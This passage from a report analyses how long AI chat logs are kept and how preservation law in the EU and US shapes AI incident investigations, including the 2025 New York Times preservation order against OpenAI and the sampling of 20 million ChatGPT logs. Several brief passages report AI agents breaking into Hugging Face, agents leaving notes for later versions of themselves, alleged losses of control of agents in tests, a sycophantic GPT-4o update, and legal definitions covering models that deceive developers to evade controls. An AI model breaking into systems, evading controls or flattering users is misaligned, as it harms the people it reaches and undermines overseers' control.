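The penalties also favour deletion. A company normally faces no penalty for deleting a log on schedule, before anyone has complained, but it can be fined under the GDPR for keeping personal data too long. The fine can be up to €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

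### Six months of logs, from December 2027

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

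Six months would have been long enough in the warfarin case, since a log from 1 March would have lasted until September. But the Act requires a log of events, which is not necessarily a content log. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These include the time of each use and the input that produced a match. For other systems, a provider might argue that times, versions and error codes were enough, but investigators could not use these to count wrong answers about ibuprofen.

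Each company has to keep only the logs under its control, and the model's developer might not be the system's provider. If a software firm built a drug-advice tool on the developer's API and sold it to the hospital group, the firm would be the provider and the hospital group would be the deployer. The six-month minimum would not apply to the developer's API log. The minimum also does not apply where other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

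Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, so a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because somebody asks it about painkillers. Software meant to help nurses choose treatments may count as a medical device and therefore as high-risk, but the status of a pharmacy chain's shopping assistant is less clear.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the AI Act and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations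 by national authorities.

### Reporting an incident without having logged it

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet know everything can send an incomplete report first. The European Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 presents these reports as an early warning for authorities and a way to hold providers accountable, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*.

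Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. That would be a good reason to save a copy of the faulty model, but the article doesn't require the provider to have saved the conversations.

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, which the Omnibus left unchanged (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). But it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, because it covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until then. From then on, a company that built both the model and the system will report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the Act.

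General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules. The European Commission says the duties of developers whose models pose "systemic risks" include reporting serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, which sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days. Signatories must investigate the causes of an incident, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, and keep their documentation of it for at least five years.

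The warfarin patient's stomach bleed could count as serious harm under the Code. If the developer concluded on 20 April that its model was involved, it would have until 5 May to report and would have to keep what it found for five years. But the Code sets no minimum period for storing everyday conversations, so the developer would comply even if the texts from early March had already been deleted on schedule.

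California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly:

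- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

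Bad advice about painkillers isn't on the list. Even the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify, since nobody was hurt, unless the agents' behaviour met the test for deception. The report only has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. SB 53 sets one retention period, for documents rather than logs. A developer that publishes its safety documents with redactions must keep the unredacted information for five years.

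New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep safety test results for as long as a model was in use, plus five years. Neither that version nor SB 53 required developers to store customers' conversations.

### When must a US company stop deleting?

In the United States, a company's duty to preserve evidence begins when it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. A lawyer's letter threatening to sue normally triggers the duty, and a report of a serious injury may too. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an influential employment case, Judge Shira Scheindlin explained that the company must then suspend its routine deletion and impose a legal hold. The hold must cover information the company has or controls that is relevant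 to the likely claims and defences.

A large company does not have to keep every email, according to the same judgment. Federal Rule 26 requires the exchange of evidence to be proportionate. Judges weigh the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The official notes to the federal rules also apply proportionality to preserving evidence.

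For the warfarin claim, a proportionate hold might cover every surviving conversation about blood thinners or painkillers, plus a random sample of the rest in case the search missed some. The developer could do this only if it could search its logs and exempt some from deletion. Otherwise it would have to stop deleting everyone's logs or lose evidence. OpenAI faced a similar choice on a much larger scale under the order that The New York Times obtained against it in 2025.

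The duty to preserve covers existing information and doesn't normally require a company to create new records, so a developer can keep serving ZDR customers without logs. But courts can sometimes order a company to save data it would not otherwise keep. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films. The site had logging switched off, but a federal court in California held that data passing through its servers' working memory counted as electronic information, which the court could order the site to save. The court did not punish the site for failing to save earlier data. By the same reasoning, a court could order a developer to begin logging a ZDR customer's requests, but it would have to justify the burden and the loss of privacy.

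If a company loses evidence that it had a duty to keep, lawyers call this spoliation. Federal Rule 37(e) governs the remedies for electronic data. It applies only if the company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the data and nobody can restore or replace them. The judge then has two sets of options:

- If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the deletion.
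- If the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge may presume that the data were unfavourable to the company, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against the company.

Courts cannot impose the most severe measures for carelessness, even gross carelessness. A plaintiff seeking them therefore has to prove what someone at the company intended, which is difficult when software deleted the data on a schedule set years earlier.

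In the warfarin case, Rule 37(e) would not apply to the texts that had expired before the pharmacist complained, unless the developer had another reason to foresee a lawsuit. Another four days of texts expired between the complaint and the hold. A judge could ask whether a reasonable company would have acted sooner, but might also find that 31 days of surviving texts made up for much of the loss. The patient's own conversation is still in the pharmacy chain's log, which can replace the developer's copy.

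State courts have their own rules. Except in exceptional circumstances, California's rule protects companies from sanctions for electronic data lost through the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system. Companies still have a duty to preserve evidence, so they can't simply let their usual deletion continue once they foresee a lawsuit.

### What have governments told AI companies to keep?

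| Action | Records the company must keep | Ordinary chats included? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's order to X, January 2026 | Internal documents and data relating to Grok, until the end of 2026 | Possibly |
| Subpoena to OpenAI led by New York, June 2026 | Relevant records, under the general duty to preserve | Possibly |
| Letter to OpenAI from 15 states, August 2026 | Eleven categories of material about the Hugging Face break-in, similar incidents and safety tests | Only if relevant to such an incident |
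| Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI, August 2026 | Anything that may be relevant to 16 requests about the same matters | Only if relevant to such an incident |
| Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 | No known retention order | No |
| California's suit against OpenAI, November 2026 | Relevant records, under the general duty to preserve | Only if relevant to the claims |

The Commission's order concerned Grok, a chatbot that X offers on its social network and that had produced sexual images of women and children. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reports that the Commission extended an order from the previous year about X's algorithms and illegal content. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*, the Commission acted as a precaution and had not yet opened an investigation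 into the chatbot. The words "internal documents and data" could include users' prompts or mean mainly emails, designs and test results.

CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* explains that the Commission acted under the Digital Services Act. Article 72 of that act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets the Commission order very large online platforms and search engines to keep documents it needs to check their compliance. The article would not cover a developer that sells only an API.

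The Omnibus similarly lets the AI Office order a company to keep "all data and documents" needed to check compliance with the AI Act. This power covers most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include the ChatGPT and Claude apps but not a pharmacy chain's assistant built on OpenAI's or Anthropic's API. It also covers AI systems built into very large platforms. A company that disobeys faces a fine. But the order must relate to a duty under the AI Act, and while the high-risk rules are on hold, the Act imposes few duties that would cover bad medical advice.

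The attorneys general of 15 US states wrote to OpenAI on 3 August 2026, 13 days after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The letter asks OpenAI to preserve material about the break-in, the unreleased model involved, earlier intrusions, and notes that agents left for later versions of themselves (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The request almost certainly covers the storage from the message board that OpenAI replaced in early July, if OpenAI still has it. The letter warns of sanctions for spoliation, although it is not a court order. It also makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that it had not foreseen a lawsuit.

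Alabama went further with a subpoena, which its Attorney General announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) forbids OpenAI to destroy potentially relevant documents and requires it to report any loss immediately. If a relevant document no longer exists, OpenAI must describe its contents and explain who destroyed it, when, how and why. OpenAI could hardly do this for each of a million expired log entries, but an honest account of its deletion schedule would show investigators which periods the missing logs covered.

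The New York-led subpoena could matter more for ordinary chats. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* reports that the subpoena covers subjects including sycophancy, health data and activities involving children and older people. If those subjects lead to lawsuits, users' conversations could be central evidence. But a request for company documents about sycophancy may not require OpenAI to save every chat in which its model flattered someone.

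California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court on 16 November. He accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public, and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. None of these remedies would set a general retention period for logs, but OpenAI must preserve relevant evidence because it is a party to the suit.

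Investigators may not see records even when a company preserves them. California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and will continue to share information with the attorney general.

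The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission wanted to know more about the companies' agents breaking into other organisations, and whether any victims were in the EU. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Act exempts research, and that lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents.

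The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission handles cases involving general-purpose models. Its rules on evaluating models and opening cases do not expressly allow the Commission to order that logs be kept. The Commission can impose urgent interim measures if there is a risk of serious damage, and it might use these to stop deletion. Under the same rules, the Commission may tell a developer to switch off logs of the Commission's own access to a model, to keep its evaluation confidential.

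### Logs from before the first complaint

Some laws require a developer's customers to keep records even if no one has complained. US brokers must keep communications about their business for at least three years, and these could include an AI assistant's messages to clients. Hospitals must keep medical records, including any AI advice that staff paste into them. These duties were not designed for AI incidents, and one customer's records could not show how often the model gave the same advice to other customers.

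A regulator could also order a developer to keep future logs before anyone reports a harm, much as the Commission told X to keep data before opening an investigation into Grok. The regulator would still need a suspicion or a specific legal duty to enforce, and nobody had reason to suspect the warfarin fault on 10 March. Even after December 2027, the patient's question to a shopping assistant might fall outside the six-month rule. The developer could still delete its copy on 9 April, and in Europe it would need a good reason to keep it longer.

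## What did the 2025 preservation order against OpenAI do?

From 13 May to 26 September 2025, a federal court in New York required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations and API traffic that it would normally have deleted. The order arose from a copyright lawsuit, not an AI incident, but it suspended the thirty-day deletion that also limits incident investigations. It did not cover Enterprise, Edu or zero data retention (ZDR) customers, and OpenAI promised to use the saved data only to meet legal obligations.

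### Why the publishers wanted deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. It accused them of training models on its articles without permission and of passing those articles on to users in ChatGPT's answers. The Daily News, other newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting made similar claims. To prove that ChatGPT had passed on their articles, the publishers needed logs of its answers, which the court papers call "output log data".

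In a brief quoted in MediaPost's *News Plaintiffs Dig In*, the publishers argued that after they sued, OpenAI had added filters that made it harder to get their articles out of ChatGPT. Like the doctors in the bromide case, publishers running new tests would have been questioning a different system from the one users had consulted.

The publishers also tried to measure how much was missing. Rothwell Figg's *Request for Permission to File Supplemental Letter Regarding News Plaintiffs’ Motion* (2025), filed by the Times's law firm, includes a declaration by a consultant, Lillian Dai. OpenAI had told the publishers how many Free, Plus and Pro conversations it had deleted since the lawsuit began, and had given them metadata for those it still held from December 2022 to December 2024. Dai compared the two to calculate the share deleted at different times. The public copy omits her percentages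 because OpenAI had marked the information as confidential. The publishers complained that OpenAI had given them no such figures for its API or ChatGPT Enterprise.

### From a refusal in January to an order in May

On 13 January 2025, the Times first asked the court to stop the deletions. OpenAI called the request "extraordinary" and out of proportion to the needs of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data* (2025). At a hearing on 22 January, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who was handling disputes over evidence, refused to order "wholesale preservation". But she asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and told it to explain "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not".

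On 30 April Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, told all parties to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence, but did not settle the dispute over output logs. The publishers asked OpenAI that day to stop deleting, and OpenAI replied that it was already taking reasonable steps. When the publishers returned to court a week later, OpenAI objected in *News Plaintiffs’ Request for Permission to File Supplemental Letter* (2025) that Wang had already refused them and that the two sides were still talking.

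This time Wang sided with the publishers. Her *Order* of 13 May 2025 gives two reasons: OpenAI still had not said whether it would keep the disputed chats without a court order, and the publishers' new figures suggested that it was deleting a significant number of them. She directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. On the same day, her *Amended Order* (2025) scheduled a hearing on possible claims of spoliation.

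OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused on 16 May because it had not raised any facts or law that she had overlooked. Her second *Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to ask again and invited both sides to suggest limits on the preservation, or a way to test whether the deleted chats differed from the others. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), a law firm's summary of the dispute, warns companies about the risk of such sweeping demands but says they also have an opportunity to propose narrower arrangements that better protect privacy.

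At the hearing on 27 May, Wang excluded ChatGPT Enterprise from the order. She said the order was "not forever" and that users' data would not become public, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). Two days later she told the parties to start sampling the consumer chats that OpenAI would normally have deleted within thirty days.

OpenAI appealed to Stein, who upheld the order on 26 June. His written ruling, quoted in MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025), refers only to the reasons he had given in court. One reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), was the "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

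### Are deleted chats different from saved ones?

In its 14 May letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) mainly argued that it had already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the publishers would have to study a sample anyway. OpenAI said the publishers had not shown that a sample of the saved conversations would be unrepresentative, and had not begun to analyse them.

Wang replied that this argument assumed the deleted chats did not differ materially from the saved ones. At the January hearing she had described a hypothetical user who finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. "Isn't that directly the problem?" she asked. If many users did this, the saved chats would underrepresent this kind of use, and a larger sample of them would not correct the error.

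Suppose, for illustration, that users delete 5% of their chats. If the deleted chats reproduce articles twice as often as the saved ones, the rate across all chats is only 5% higher than the rate in the saved chats. If they do so ten times as often, the overall rate is 45% higher, and about a third of the chats that reproduce articles are among the deleted ones. OpenAI's argument is therefore reasonable if deletions are few and the difference is modest, while the publishers' argument depends on a large difference or a large number of deletions. The parties kept the actual share of chats deleted secret.

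The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, accused the court of assuming without evidence that people who delete chats are probably infringers trying to "cover their tracks", but Stein's inference concerned only some of those people. Wang also presented the question as unsettled. Her *Order* of 20 June explains that the deleted chats were being kept to find out whether they differed from the saved ones, which would help her decide whether there had been spoliation.

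That gave the publishers a strong practical argument. Nobody could compare the two groups of chats if OpenAI kept deleting one, and OpenAI could still delete the preserved chats later if they turned out to be ordinary. But the same argument could justify holding almost any company's deleted data, so a court that accepts it needs to limit how long the comparison can take.

An incident investigator faces the same sampling problem even if no user has anything to hide, because people may be more likely to delete chats about sensitive subjects. OpenAI gave the example of a chat about a relative's health or immigration status.

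### Privacy, cost and the users' objections

OpenAI told the court that the order made it break legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations. It normally deleted texts that users had chosen not to keep, or that it had agreed with customers not to keep. In the brief quoted by MediaPost, the publishers answered that no data would leave the company, and that OpenAI's privacy policy already warned users that legal requirements could delay deletion.

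The publishers' answer addresses disclosure but not the other risks of keeping data. As EFF pointed out, hackers can steal stored data and law enforcement can demand it. EFF also feared that some people who ask ChatGPT about their health and finances would stop if they could not delete what they wrote. An exception in a privacy policy may make a delay in deleting data lawful, but few users would have expected the delay to last for months because of someone else's copyright dispute.

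OpenAI argued that compliance was "not a switch-flip" because it required engineering work, infrastructure changes and extra computing power, and some of its services posed special difficulties. The publishers thought these concerns "overstated" for a company that already stored tens of billions of conversations. But besides storing more text, engineers have to find every process that deletes data, stop it for some customers and not others, and keep the preserved data somewhere separate. OpenAI's letter gave no estimate in money or staff time. The company offered to describe the work in a sworn statement and admitted that the work had begun, which made it hard to argue that compliance was impossible.

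The two sides also blamed each other for the delay. OpenAI denied deleting chats in response to the lawsuit and said it had explained its retention rules to the publishers' lawyers in February 2024, almost ten months before they objected. The publishers said they found out in November 2024. If OpenAI was right, the publishers could have acted much sooner, although a company's duty to preserve evidence doesn't depend on a request from the other side.

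Many users learned about the order only in June. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that a post on X complaining about the order drew more than a million views. OpenAI confirmed that it had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May.

Users had little success in court. Wang rejected a motion filed for the company Spark Innovations because a company needs a lawyer and the man who filed it was not one. On 6 June Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user without a lawyer, asked to join the case to defend his right to have his chats deleted. He called the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang disagreed, saying that the order only made a private company keep certain data for a lawsuit and that courts are not law enforcement agencies.

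Wang refused Hunt's request partly because he had not stated a legal claim and because the case was about copyright, not users' privacy. She also ruled that he was too late, because the publishers had described the deletions in a court filing in February. That seems harsh, since an ordinary user had little reason to follow the filings in a copyright case, and Hunt applied less than four weeks after the order. Users therefore depended on OpenAI to argue for their privacy, although the company also had its own reasons to resist handing evidence to the publishers.

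### Whose conversations did OpenAI have to keep?

The wording of 13 May had no exception for any product. After the hearing of 27 May, the position was as follows, according to the list that Lightcap published for customers:

| Service | Did the order apply? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | OpenAI kept deleted and temporary chats beyond thirty days |
| ChatGPT Team | Yes | OpenAI kept deleted and unsaved chats beyond thirty days |
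| API on ordinary terms | Yes | OpenAI kept prompts and responses beyond thirty days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | Administrators' retention settings still applied |
| API with zero data retention | No | OpenAI had no stored text to keep |

ChatGPT Team, since renamed ChatGPT Business, was OpenAI's plan for smaller businesses. The order therefore applied to a clinic on that plan just as it did to a consumer, while a large hospital on the Enterprise plan could still have its staff's chats deleted.

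The order did not cover Enterprise or ZDR customers, for different reasons. OpenAI stored Enterprise chats, but Wang chose to leave them out. ZDR traffic left no text to preserve. Wang could perhaps have tried to make OpenAI start recording it, as the court did in the TorrentSpy case, but her order applied only to logs that OpenAI "would otherwise" have deleted.

### How the order ended

The publishers and OpenAI agreed to end the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York entered their agreement on 9 October. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let OpenAI return to its usual deletion schedule for most new data, with several exceptions.

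OpenAI had to keep the texts it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The exception depended on where the request was made, not on the user's nationality, so it covered an American who had used ChatGPT on holiday in Paris. The agreement released OpenAI from keeping the excepted texts but set no date for deleting them. Under the GDPR, OpenAI would have needed another good reason to keep personal data from Europe.

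Under a second exception, OpenAI had to keep preserving the output logs of accounts linked to almost 90 web domains that the publishers had listed, wherever the requests came from. Most of the domains appear to be news sites, but the agreement doesn't explain how the publishers chose them. OpenAI also had to discuss any domains the publishers wanted to add. The publishers kept their right to seek penalties for chats that OpenAI had deleted earlier.

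A hold on particular accounts could be useful in an AI incident. In the warfarin case, the developer could have kept all the pharmacy chain's traffic without also keeping millions of unrelated people's conversations. This hold would have worked well if the chain's own instructions had caused the fault, but it would have missed wrong answers given through other customers' software.

In an update on 22 October, OpenAI described the data it still held as "limited historical April–September 2025 user data" and said that it would not go to the Times, the court or anyone else "at this time". The range probably starts in April because data from the previous thirty days was still awaiting deletion when Wang issued the order in May. Some of the chats may be much older, because the order required OpenAI to keep even a conversation from 2023 if the user deleted it in June 2025.

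### What could an incident investigator have done with the held data?

The order would have helped most with harms that came to light slowly. On 26 September 2025, an ordinary thirty-day API log would have reached back only to 27 August. If OpenAI had kept logs for the full thirty days until May and then complied with the order at once, the held texts would have reached back more than five months, to mid-April, which is long enough for both the warfarin complaint and the bromide case.

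The order may also have preserved records of a real incident. An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering was live from 24 April to about 29 April. Under the usual thirty-day limit, the last deleted and temporary chats from those days would have disappeared in late May, after the order arrived. If OpenAI's engineers stopped the deletions quickly enough, many of those chats survived in the held data. Combined with the chats saved in users' accounts, they would have been a better basis for measuring the flattery than the saved chats alone.

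However, OpenAI's safety staff could not freely search the held data. Lightcap wrote that only a "small, audited OpenAI legal and security team" could open it, and only as necessary to meet legal obligations. This restriction was OpenAI's own commitment. The order of 13 May required OpenAI to keep the data separate, and Wang later described the purpose as limited to litigation, but the order has no such rule about access. A voluntary OpenAI study of sycophancy would not have counted as a legal obligation, but a subpoena from a state attorney general might have, if it required OpenAI to search those records.

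The restriction has a good case behind it. These users had asked for deletion or used a temporary chat, and a court had overridden their choice for one purpose. If staff could then search the texts for any worthwhile reason, every lawsuit could turn deleted conversations into a general research archive. But the restriction also means that a company could hold evidence of a harm while the people responsible for preventing that harm were unable to read it.

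Even with access, an investigator could not have estimated an error rate from the held data alone. The held data consisted mainly of deleted chats, chats that people never meant to save, and API logs. Saved chats were stored elsewhere, so a fair count would have had to include both sets without counting any conversation twice. After the October agreement, requests from Europe could also disappear from the held data but not from the saved chats, which would have distorted any comparison between countries.

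The order could not recover chats that OpenAI had already deleted, including those deleted in the more than 16 months between the start of the lawsuit and 13 May 2025. It also preserved no record of what a model told a nurse through a hospital's zero-data-retention (ZDR) software. OpenAI resumed most of its usual deletion for traffic after 26 September, so the order would not have helped someone investigating a fault that began that November.

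The order may even have led some customers to leave fewer records. Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, thought that paying API customers might move to competitors whose retention promises the court had not overridden. Those who qualified could have stayed with OpenAI and applied for zero data retention (ZDR). Either way, OpenAI would have lost the thirty days of these customers' logs that it could search before the order.

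## Could the preserved ChatGPT logs be measured?

The preserved logs could be measured only in part. In the New York Times case, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for passages copied from the publishers' articles and found about one per million. That estimate is usable for the conversations he searched but is a weaker guide to ChatGPT as a whole, because OpenAI had deleted many conversations before anyone drew the sample, replaced some of the selected ones, and masked words in many others. The publishers have asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample.

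### From a stored chat to a searchable one

For about a month, OpenAI keeps each ChatGPT conversation in "30-day tables", databases that its engineers can easily search for particular words. According to the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI then deletes the conversation or compresses it for long-term storage. Compression preserves all the text, but nobody can search it until it is decompressed.

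In a brief of 23 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the court that it had no feasible way to search this archive for the publishers' articles. It said it would first have to unpack the archive and then pay every month to store the text. The costs of both steps are redacted in the public copy. Vincent Monaco, the OpenAI employee who gave most of the technical evidence, declared in August 2025 that he knew of no earlier attempt to retrieve individual records from offline storage.

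With a sample, OpenAI doesn't have to unpack every record. It still has to retrieve the selected records, unpack them, remove personal details, and put the result where the other side's experts can search it. Monaco estimated that removing personal details from 20 million records would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it. Records or words can go missing at each stage. If copied passages were more common in the missing text than in the rest, the final count will be too low.

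The same stages would slow down the warfarin investigation. Chats saved in the developer's own app still exist in June, but if the developer stores them as OpenAI does, those from March are in the archive. On 24 April, the developer could have searched the chats for "warfarin" within minutes, at least back to 25 March, but by June the same search would be an engineering project.

### How 120 million logs became 20 million

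The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected that its costs would rise with every extra record and offered 20 million. The publishers accepted this as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more.

OpenAI then changed its position and wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works, as the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains. Its privacy argument was reasonable, since the publishers themselves had estimated that at most 0.006% of the data (1,200 of 20 million conversations) might be relevant. In a letter of 14 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages.

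However, the filtered set would have been much worse for measurement, because the publishers could have checked the conversations OpenAI's search found but not looked for any it missed. In music publishers' similar case against Anthropic, the court refused to order a search of six months of conversations, and Anthropic offered five million prompts and responses without filtering them for relevance.

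On 7 November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and on 2 December she refused to reconsider. Her reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), was that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk once it had de-identified the logs and a protective order restricted their use. Judge Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. The publishers can search the logs but can copy or print only what is directly relevant, according to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

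On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, which the company had compiled for its own use. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs predate OpenAI's filter for blocking copied text. They could help show how ChatGPT behaved without the filter. But the publishers say that neither set includes chats in which ChatGPT fetched web pages to answer a question, so those chats appear almost only in the earlier set of 20 million.

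The sample of 20 million logs was about 0.03% of the total, or one record in 3,000, based on the figure of over 60 billion records in OpenAI's brief of May 2025. The publishers write that OpenAI compressed "tens of billions" of ChatGPT logs, which could put the share anywhere from 0.02% to 0.1%. The sample's share of the logs from the period it covers was probably a little higher than 0.03%, because the 60 billion may include later chats.

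A random sample of 20 million records is about as precise whether it comes from 60 billion records or 600 billion. The number of cases in the sample and whether every record had the same chance of selection matter more than the share of records sampled.

### What can 20 million logs show?

Suppose ChatGPT copies a news passage in one conversation per million. A random sample of 20 million conversations would then contain about 20 cases on average, and usually between 12 and 29. When investigators expect λ cases of a rare event, the probability of finding none is about e^(−λ), or two in a billion when λ is 20. Investigators would therefore almost certainly find copying in a random sample of this size, and could roughly estimate how often it happens.

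The real result was close to this. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million logs, or 1.2 per million, according to the company's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could be between about 0.8 and 1.8 per million. OpenAI described such rates as "minute", but the same rate across 60 billion conversations would mean about 72,000 copies, with a range of 46,000 to 107,000. A developer reporting an incident should give both the rate and the total, since either one alone can mislead.

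OpenAI also listed the rates that the publishers' own experts had found:

| Publisher | Copies per million conversations | Copies this would mean in 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| The Times and the Daily News group | 1.1 | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.2 | 4 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The Intercept's rate can't come from the 20 million logs alone, because that would mean finding 0.4 of a copy. It would fit two copies in all 108 million conversations that OpenAI produced. Some of these rates may therefore describe different sets of logs, and they shouldn't be added together.

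OpenAI's expert and the Times's expert got similar results, which suggests that the search is repeatable. But if both searched the same 20 million logs, their agreement is not evidence that those logs resemble the rest.

In their first reports, the experts identified 68 alleged copies across the 108 million conversations, or 0.6 per million. If these include OpenAI's 24, the 88 million extra logs contained only 44, or 0.5 per million. That is less than half the rate in the other 20 million, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The extra logs date from before the filter, so one would expect them to have a higher rate. One possible reason for the lower rate is that they contain no chats in which ChatGPT had fetched an article from the web. The experts may also have searched the two collections differently, or OpenAI may have picked the extra logs in a way that left out some kinds of chat.

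All these rates have the same weakness as dividing bad warfarin answers by all requests, because most of the 20 million conversations probably had nothing to do with the news. If the publishers were right that 0.006% of them, or 1,200, might be relevant, 24 copies among those would be one in 50. This only roughly illustrates how much the choice of total matters, because the publishers made their estimate for a different purpose.

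A sample of 120 million would have contained about 120 cases at one per million, and chance would have shifted the result by about 18% either way instead of 44%. It would also have made comparisons over time more practical. Spread over 24 months, 20 million logs provide about 830,000 a month, with less than one expected case per month, while the larger sample would have provided about five. The warfarin investigators would face the same limit in comparing error rates from week to week. But a larger sample from the same archive would still contain none of the chats that OpenAI had already deleted.

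Experiments can't replace the logs, because they help establish what the models can be made to do but not how often users got copied text. OpenAI's expert prompted its models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copies in more than 68,000 responses. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with any rate up to about 44 per million responses, so the experiment was far too small to detect a rate of one per million. When he used prompts designed to force copying, ChatGPT reproduced an average of 2.3% of the text of 19 articles. The publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts and extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles.

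### Replacing the missing logs

The publishers allege that OpenAI deleted more than a million of the selected conversations, 5% of the sample, before producing them, and replaced them with others. They say it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at 10%, but their figures add up to a little under 9%.

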